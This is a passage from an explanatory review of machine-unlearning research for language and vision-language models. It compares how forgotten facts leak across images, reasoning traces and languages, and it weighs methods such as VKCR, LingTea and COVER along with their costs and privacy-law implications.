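MMUnlearner lowered scores on picture questions the most and scores on text questions the least. In Qwen2-VL, scores fell by 11 points with pictures and by less than one point in text. Huo and colleagues designed the method to do this, but UNLINK-VL would count the result as a failure because anyone who types the person's name can still get the facts.

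Gradient ascent with picture questions harmed text answers more than picture answers in both models. As in UNLINK-VL, ordinary unlearning with pictures also affected text, though here the effect could just be damage to the models. The models also hadn't learned these people very well. Even before unlearning, they got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right, so these results are weaker evidence about well-known faces.

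Each aim suits a different request. Someone who doesn't want strangers to identify them from a photograph may not mind if the model can still answer questions that include their name. Someone who wants their data deleted needs the facts gone in both formats, and so does a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge. If a model scores low on picture questions, researchers also need to ask in text to tell which aim the method has achieved.

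### Models that write out their reasoning

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and those steps can reveal a fact that the answer leaves out. Like Huo and colleagues, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) want to stop a particular picture from leading the model to private information, while still letting a permitted text question retrieve it. Their paper, *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, applies this aim to the reasoning as well as the answer.

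Researchers added written reasoning to two benchmarks, CLEAR and MLLMU-Bench, then scored how much sensitive information appeared in each model's reasoning. On MLLMU-Bench, the unlearning method NPO lowered the overlap between LLaVA's final answers and the correct ones from 73 to 55 out of 100. The leakage score for its reasoning fell only from 99 to 87, so testing the answers alone would have missed most of the leakage.

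Their method, Visual-Keyed Counterfactual Rebinding (VKCR), has the model reason about a target picture and finds the first point where the reasoning contains the private information or an invented replacement. It makes that continuation less likely and favours one that describes only what the picture supports. It then tests the model and repeats the correction on cases that still fail. On the same benchmark, this lowered leakage in the reasoning to 35 and answer overlap to 31, but answer overlap for people whose information should be kept also fell, from 69 to 59. Li and colleagues report that the model could still answer text-only questions.

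The CLEAR model was also shown a different picture or a blank one, to check that removal was tied to the target picture. The table gives the leakage scores for the model's reasoning.

| Picture shown | Before unlearning | After VKCR |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 50.3 | 7.4 |
| A different picture | 22.5 | 19.0 |
| Blank | 15.5 | 13.2 |

The change is clearly specific to the target picture, which is what Li and colleagues wanted. But the model now reveals less when it sees the target than when it sees nothing. If the blank picture before unlearning serves as a rough stand-in for a model that doesn't recognise the person, residual access is:

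$$R = \frac{7.4 - 15.5}{50.3 - 15.5} \approx -0.23$$

A model that had only stopped recognising the person should score about the same with the person's picture as with a blank one. The lower score with the person's picture suggests that the model still recognises something about it and has learned not to give the information when it does. Li and colleagues say that they measure only behaviour and don't claim to have erased an internal pathway.

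VKCR also left more leakage on multiple-choice questions from the MLLMU-Bench version, where the score was still 69, about twice as high as when the model wrote free answers or filled in blanks. The main experiments used two ordinary vision-language models that wrote out their reasoning, but the results followed the same pattern on R1-Onevision-7B-RL, a model trained specifically to reason.

### Speech and video

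*Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, a survey by Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), describes audio and video as comparatively underexplored. Its table of representative benchmarks includes only one devoted to audio, UnSLU-BENCH, which covers four languages and tests whether a model can forget a particular speaker's data and still identify the intent of spoken commands. For video, the survey lists a collection of 13,000 clips of 101 kinds of action.

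Researchers could use speech to ask for a forgotten fact in two ways. They could read a TOFU question aloud, which requires the model to recognise the same words it would otherwise read. Or they could play a recording of a famous person and ask where the speaker was born, which requires the model to recognise the voice. In both cases, they would first have to check that the original model could answer such questions.

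### Failing to recognise and failing to decode

A wrong answer to a question asked with a photograph doesn't show that the fact is gone, because the model may not have recognised the person. Translated questions have a similar problem, since the model may misunderstand the language, but that is easier to check.

Researchers can test whether an unlearned model still understands Hindi, or a cipher, by using it to ask about facts the model was meant to keep. A similar test with pictures of other people doesn't show that the model still recognises the person the unlearned fact is about. Recognising a face depends on knowledge about that particular person, and unlearning may remove this knowledge along with the fact or instead of it.

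Let $s$ be the chance that a model recognises the person in a photograph, $k$ the chance that it then gives the right answer, and $g$ the chance that it guesses correctly without recognising them. The chance of a correct answer is $s\,k + (1 - s)\,g$. If a retain-only model never recognises the person and can only guess, residual access for the photograph is:

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{U}}\,(k_{\text{U}} - g)}{s_{\text{FT}}\,(k_{\text{FT}} - g)}$$

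In an invented example, the original model has $s = 0.9$, $k = 0.9$ and $g = 0.1$. One unlearning method lowers recall of the fact, $k$, to 0.5 without changing recognition, $s$. Another lowers $s$ to 0.45 without changing $k$. Both unlearned models answer 46% of the picture questions correctly, which gives $R = 0.5$. If the chance of recalling the fact from the name is the same as $k$, the first model answers 50% of the text questions correctly and the second still answers 90%.

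To tell these cases apart, researchers can ask each model who is in the photograph, then ask for the fact with the photograph alone, the name alone, and both together. A model may refuse to name people in photographs even when it recognises them, so the first check might require multiple-choice questions or a trained decoder. Researchers should also test a retain-only model on the same pictures, if one exists, because a photograph can reveal someone's approximate age or occupation.

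Testing a model with one photograph of a person isn't enough. Photographs of the same face can vary more than translations of the same question, because the angle, the person's age and the setting can all change. UNLINK-VL holds out one image of each subject and MLLMU-Bench alters the portraits, so neither would show much about whether a model that fails to recognise someone in those images would recognise them in an older one.

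## What it costs to unlearn every language and format

The direct remedy for leakage between languages is to translate the forget set and unlearn the translations too. The developer then has to produce the translations and accept whatever damage the extra unlearning does to the model.

### Which languages to unlearn

Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, studied false information that enters a model through a single language. They took 100 news stories, added a false claim to each, and had GPT-4o write 10,000 true articles and 2,000 fake ones. The true articles were always in English. The fake ones were in English or one of eight other languages, to imitate a developer whose filters catch harmful text in English but miss it in other languages. They trained a copy of Llama 3 8B for each of the nine fake-article languages and asked each copy about the false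 claims in all nine.

The claims spread unevenly between languages. Each copy repeated at least 60 of the 100 claims when asked in the language of the fake articles. When asked in a different language, it often repeated more than 40 if both languages had plenty of training text. The copy that learned the claims in Hausa repeated 82 of them in Hausa, but at most 11 in any other language. A copy trained only on true articles repeated almost none of the claims.

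Lu and Koehn then applied gradient difference, using newly written articles about the same stories. When the original fake articles were in English, unlearning in English removed 94% of the fake answers, whatever the language of the question. The table shows the change in fake answers when the original articles were in another language.

| Forget set in | Asked in English | Asked in the language of the fake articles | Asked in other languages with much text | Asked in other languages with little text |
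|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −90% | −55% | −63% | Smaller drop, some increases |
| The language of the fake articles | +11% | −97% | Little change | −84% |
| 20 unrelated languages | +30% | – | +25% | +117% |
| English and the language of the fake articles | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed | Nearly all removed |

Adding languages therefore didn't help by itself. Unlearning in 20 languages worked in the three that Lu and Koehn checked, but it made fake answers more common in other languages. They conclude that unlearning pushed the information into those languages instead of removing it.

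The training data may have contributed, because Lu and Koehn describe translating only the forget set, which would leave the retain set (the articles the model should keep) in English. A model could then reduce its loss partly by getting worse at the forget languages in general. Unlearning only in the language of the fake articles did lower scores on translated maths and science questions, by 47 points in Chinese, while the combined approach hardly changed them. But general damage doesn't explain why fake answers became more common. Repeating the experiment with a translated retain set would show how much the imbalance matters.

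The combined approach needs only two languages, but the developer has to know which language the model learned the claim in. Lu and Koehn suggest looking for the language in which the text has the lowest perplexity, meaning the model predicts it best. The copy trained on Armenian fake articles had a perplexity of 1.09 on them, compared with 3.43 for the original Llama 3, and perplexity in the other languages changed much less. But a developer removing a fact learned in pretraining has no earlier model to compare with. The model may also have learned the fact from dozens of languages, while each of Lu and Koehn's models learned the claims from only one.

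### How LingTea unlearns several languages at once

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, start from a list of languages and unlearn all of them in one run. Their method, LingTea, tries to protect other knowledge by keeping the model close to a frozen copy of the original, called the teacher. The teacher may be poor at some of the languages, so the method relies on it only as far as it seems competent:

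1. For each sentence in the forget and retain sets, pick one of the languages at random and use that translation.
2. On the forget sentences, apply gradient ascent.
3. On the retain sentences, compute two losses. One measures how far the model's predictions are from the teacher's, and the other is the ordinary training loss on the text itself.
4. Mix the two according to $\kappa$, the teacher's average probability for the correct tokens.

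With $\mathcal{L}_f$ for the forget loss and $\lambda$ for the weight on retention, the total is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda\left[\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}\right]$$

For example, suppose the teacher gives the tokens of a French sentence an average probability of 0.6 and those of its Telugu translation 0.2. The model then learns mostly from the teacher on the French sentence ($\kappa = 0.6$) and mostly from the text itself on the Telugu one ($\kappa = 0.2$).

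Choi and colleagues tested LingTea on models with up to 3 billion parameters. In one test, they trained the largest BLOOM model they tested to unlearn 32 sentences in ten languages. Its accuracy at predicting the next token in those sentences fell from 36% to 18% in English and from 27% to 17% in four languages with little training text. Its accuracy on other sentences fell by only about one or two points.

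However, before unlearning, BLOOM predicted the forget sentences no better than the other sentences (35.8% against 36.6% in English). It had apparently not memorised them, so it had little to forget. A model that never saw them would probably score far above 18%. The test shows that LingTea can make chosen sentences less likely in ten languages at once, but not that it removes memorised text.

A second test used 32 facts that the model did partly know, in nine languages. The table shows BLOOM's percentage accuracy. The comparison method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

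| Method | Facts to forget, English | Facts to forget, five languages with much text | Facts to forget, three with a medium amount | Other facts, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 24.4 | 14.6 | 46.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 16.7 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 40.8 |
| LingTea | 19.8 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 47.1 |

LingTea removed about as much knowledge as the comparison method and damaged the models less. It worked less well in the smaller of two XGLM models, where accuracy on the English facts fell only from 28% to 25%.

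In *μ²-Bench*, LingTea outperformed its rivals on larger models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, after a search for settings that kept about 90% of the original probability on the facts to be retained. But Choi and colleagues found that forgetting got harder when they quadrupled the number of sentences. They point out that, in ten languages, this means forty times as many sentences as the original set in one language.

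### Counting the examples

TOFU's largest standard forget set covers 20 authors and has 400 question-answer pairs. Translating it into all 174 language-script combinations that Skow and colleagues cover gives $400 \times 174 = 69{,}600$ question-answer pairs. A developer who wants to preserve the model's knowledge of the other 180 authors in every language needs another $3{,}600 \times 174 = 626{,}400$ pairs.

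Rewordings multiply the total again. Skow and colleagues wrote an average of about 13 rewordings for each English question, so translating those for the 400 forget questions would add roughly 920,000. Ciphers and photographs would increase the total further.

Machine translation makes such numbers practical, but someone has to check the results, because a garbled translation can train the model to avoid an answer other than the intended one. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 translations per language for Lizzo and Heck in Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and between 93% and 99% passed. Those four languages have far more text than most of the 174. Skow and colleagues tried to check their own translations by translating them back into English, but in 19 languages the check failed for more than half of the pairs.

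Translating a forget set also makes more copies of information that someone wants deleted. This doesn't matter when the set describes invented authors, but a developer handling a deletion request would have to send a real person's details through a translation system and show samples to reviewers.

### The damage from unlearning in every language

Skow and colleagues tested full coverage on a small scale. They unlearned the facts in one, three or all six of the languages in which their nine models had been taught. The table gives averages over the nine models. "Full leakage" is the share of answers about forgotten authors that reveal everything in the correct answer, and "gibberish" is the share that are unreadable. The last column shows how much the probability of correct answers fell for authors the models were meant to remember.

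| Languages used for unlearning | Full leakage | Gibberish | Loss on facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

Skow and colleagues conclude that unlearning in every language does more damage to retained facts and to multilingual generation. Their figures only partly support this. The loss on retained facts was higher with six languages than with the best three, but about the same as with English alone. The comparison also favours the best three, because the researchers chose them partly on the basis of damage to retained facts.

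The increase in gibberish is clearer. The rate is more than five times that of unlearning in English alone, though unlearning in three languages already produced most of the increase. The gibberish comes from answers about the forgotten authors. An unreadable answer there is worse than "I don't know", but it isn't evidence that the model writes worse about anything else.

After unlearning in all six languages, about one answer in seven still revealed the whole fact. All the models had met Skow and colleagues' stopping rule, which is based on probabilities, so a model can pass such a test and still write out the answer quite often. Nobody has measured the damage from unlearning in all 174 languages, and six are too few to extrapolate from.

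The damage may also depend on which languages a developer adds. Farashah and colleagues unlearned the same facts in one language at a time. Perplexity on ordinary text in ten languages rose by an average of 0.55 after unlearning in English and 1.44 after unlearning in Farsi.

### Choosing a few languages with COVER

If a developer can unlearn in only a few languages, the best choice is the set that leaves the least access to the knowledge in the others. Skow and colleagues call this limit a language budget. For three groups of six languages, and with three models, they tried every set of three languages and measured residual access in the three left out.

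The choice of set made a large difference. The best sets left between 20% and 46% of the original access, depending on the model and the group of languages, and the worst left between 30% and 66%.

The languages that work best alone don't necessarily make the best set. In the group with mixed scripts, unlearning in English alone worked best and in Japanese alone worked worst. But in the first full comparison, the best set of three for both Tiny Aya and Qwen was Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, and the worst was English, Spanish and Chinese. Perhaps unlearning in other languages carries over to Japanese so poorly that the developer has to unlearn in Japanese directly.

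COVER, their method for choosing a set, needs no translations of the facts to forget. It uses harmless text instead:

1. Take about 200 harmless questions, translated into every language under consideration, and record the model's vector for the last token of each one at every layer.
2. For each pair of languages, check how well the model matches a question with its translation. The margin is the similarity between the two, minus the similarity between the question and the closest wrong match in the other language.
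3. For each possible set of languages, find the best source for every language left out, meaning the one with the highest margin.
4. Rank the sets by how well they cover the languages left out, and unlearn in the languages of the top set.

Write $a_{s,t}(i,j)$ for the similarity between question $i$ in language $s$ and question $j$ in language $t$, averaged over the layers. The margin from $s$ to $t$ is then an average over all the questions:

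$$M_{s \to t} = \text{mean}_i\left[a_{s,t}(i,i) - \max_{j \neq i} a_{s,t}(i,j)\right]$$

The simplest version of step 4, called fixed coverage, averages the best margins over the set $T$ of languages left out:

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\,\max_{s \in S}\, M_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a developer can get reliable translations of a fact in English, Spanish and Hindi, but can unlearn it in only two of those languages. The fact should also disappear in French and Nepali. The table gives the margins.

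| Source | To English | To Spanish | To Hindi | To French | To Nepali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.30 | – | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Hindi | 0.15 | 0.12 | – | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Under fixed coverage, the best pair is English and Hindi, because Spanish mostly covers languages that English already covers. English and Hindi cover Spanish at 0.30, French at 0.32 and Nepali at 0.25, an average of 0.29. Spanish and Hindi average 0.28. A developer who ranked the languages one by one would instead choose English and Spanish, which have the highest average margins (0.22 and 0.20, compared with 0.16 for Hindi). That pair covers Hindi at 0.15, French at 0.32 and Nepali at 0.10, an average of 0.19.

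The full version of COVER replaces this average with a ranker trained on past experiments. The ranker uses six measures, including the coverage of the worst-covered language, how uneven the coverage is, and whether a second source also reaches each language. Skow and colleagues fitted it to results from 180 language sets, each averaged over five runs, so it depends on 900 earlier unlearning runs.

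### How much COVER helps

Unlearning used three of six languages (English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili), and the next table shows residual access, in per cent, in the other three. A and B are two new sets of authors to forget. "Average set" is the mean over all 20 sets of three languages, and "earlier best" reuses the three languages that worked best on a previous forget set.

| Model and forget set | Average set | Fixed coverage | Earlier best | COVER |
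|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, A | 39.2 | 28.5 | 32.2 | 28.5 |
| Tiny Aya, B | 36.6 | 26.7 | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| Qwen, A | 49.9 | 43.2 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen, B | 47.1 | 40.9 | 42.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama, A | 48.7 | 45.0 | 37.4 | 44.9 |
| Llama, B | 49.9 | 43.7 | 42.4 | 42.4 |

COVER left 7.8% to 27.3% less access to the unlearned knowledge than the average set of languages did. But for Tiny Aya and Qwen, the ranker chose the same languages as fixed coverage, which needs no past experiments. For Llama on set A, reusing the earlier best set of languages worked much better than either method.

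The ranker looks more useful on LUME, a benchmark of short stories and biographies. COVER lowered access in Qwen by 21.3% there, compared with 3.9% for fixed coverage, and chose the best of the 20 sets in both runs. This test used only one forget set and one model.

These comparisons are harder to interpret because the languages left out differ from one set to another. If COVER unlearns in Nepali directly, Nepali no longer counts in the average. Some of the gain may therefore come from moving difficult languages into the training data, not from better transfer. A developer still benefits from that, but the gain is weaker evidence of how COVER would do when the difficult languages can't be chosen because they lack good translations.

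Lower probabilities also made less difference to what the models wrote. After COVER, about a quarter of answers across the six languages in the mixed-script group still revealed everything, compared with 27% to 29% for three comparison sets.

Skow and colleagues also tested COVER on real news. They used 100 documents with human translations in eight languages from LORELEI, a collection of news text in languages with few resources for language technology. When prompts came from the beginning of a document, COVER lowered residual access in the languages left out by 6.1% in Tiny Aya and 2.6% in Qwen. When prompts came from the middle, the reductions were 2.0% and 0.9%.

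These reductions are relative to the average set. The published figures imply that about 70% of the original access remained in Tiny Aya and over 85% in Qwen. Tiny Aya also became less accurate when generating text from documents it was meant to keep. So however well the developer chooses a few languages, unlearning whole documents in them leaves most of the access in the others.

Scoring more languages would take little computation, because COVER compares them in pairs. A pool of 174 languages has 862,924 possible sets of three. But Skow and colleagues tested COVER only on groups of six or eight languages, and here three source languages would have to cover the other 171.

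### The choices open to a developer

**Training on more routes** has the strongest supporting evidence, at least for the routes the developer includes. It makes more sense when a fact has a known, narrow source than for widely covered subjects like virology. For a private person who appears only in Hungarian text, Lu and Koehn's results suggest that the developer should unlearn in both Hungarian and English. Each deletion request would need its own translations, and Bronec and Helcl note that every current method that removes a measurable amount of knowledge also makes the model noticeably worse. Handling many requests in succession adds to the damage.

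**Targeting shared layers**, as MUTE does for languages and CrossInf does for text and pictures, could avoid having to unlearn in each language separately. But nobody has shown that these methods remove the knowledge, and UNLEARN still needed data in every language to find the shared part of a fact.

Bronec and Helcl propose another version, which would combine unlearning with editing methods such as ROME. They would use the NPO loss to find a value vector that makes the old answer unlikely, rather than one that produces a new answer. They had not tested this when they published the proposal.

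**Filtering the data before pretraining** avoids the damage from unlearning, and a model can't leak a fact it was never trained on in any language, cipher or picture. But the developer has to know what to exclude before training starts, so filtering can't help with a removal request that arrives afterwards. Training sets are also too large for people to check by hand, and Lu and Koehn say that filters often fail on text that isn't in English. In their experiment, false claims from articles in one other language also turned up in answers to English questions, but they assumed that the filter would fail and didn't measure how often real filters do.

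Filtering may also fail to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model. Bronec and Helcl argue that a model can work some of it out from general biology and chemistry, even if its training data never included the dangerous text. Removing those subjects would make the model much less useful. They think training the model to refuse may be more appropriate, although refusals have the weakness that led Li and colleagues to propose unlearning.

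**Accepting some leakage and monitoring it** takes the fewest resources and leaves the model's abilities intact. A company that runs a chatbot can filter answers before users see them, and translating every answer into English first might let the filter cover many languages at once. But users have found ways around such filters, and an encoded answer might pass unnoticed. Filters also can't protect a model whose weights are public, since anyone can run the model without them. Lizzo and Heck recommend that researchers at least report which routes they have tested, so that nobody mistakes success in English for success everywhere.

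A chatbot's developer can combine these options by filtering what is foreseeable, unlearning each fact in the known languages, and checking the chatbot's answers for anything that remains. A developer who publishes the weights has to do all the work before release.

### What deletion requests require

Choi and colleagues say that the right to deletion under European and Californian privacy law extends to data held in machine-learning models. Bronec and Helcl say more cautiously that developers "may be obliged" to remove personal information. Neither paper discusses whether a developer would breach that duty if the model still gave the answer only in Telugu, or how much remaining access a regulator would tolerate.

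If the law requires only that users can't get the information in practice, an output filter might be enough for a chatbot. Training the model to say "I don't know" wouldn't be enough if the law requires the information to be removed from the model itself. Bronec and Helcl note that a model needs to know something about a person in order to refuse questions about them. They also warn that suppressed answers can reveal that the person's data was in the training set, especially when the weights are public.

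Lizzo and Heck acknowledge that no amount of testing can certify deletion. Bronec and Helcl expect that provable removal will probably always require retraining on cleaned data. They see unlearning as a way to retrain less often, by handling requests as they arrive until enough have built up to justify a new training run. Until that run, the protection of the person who made the request depends on how many recovery routes the developer thought to close.
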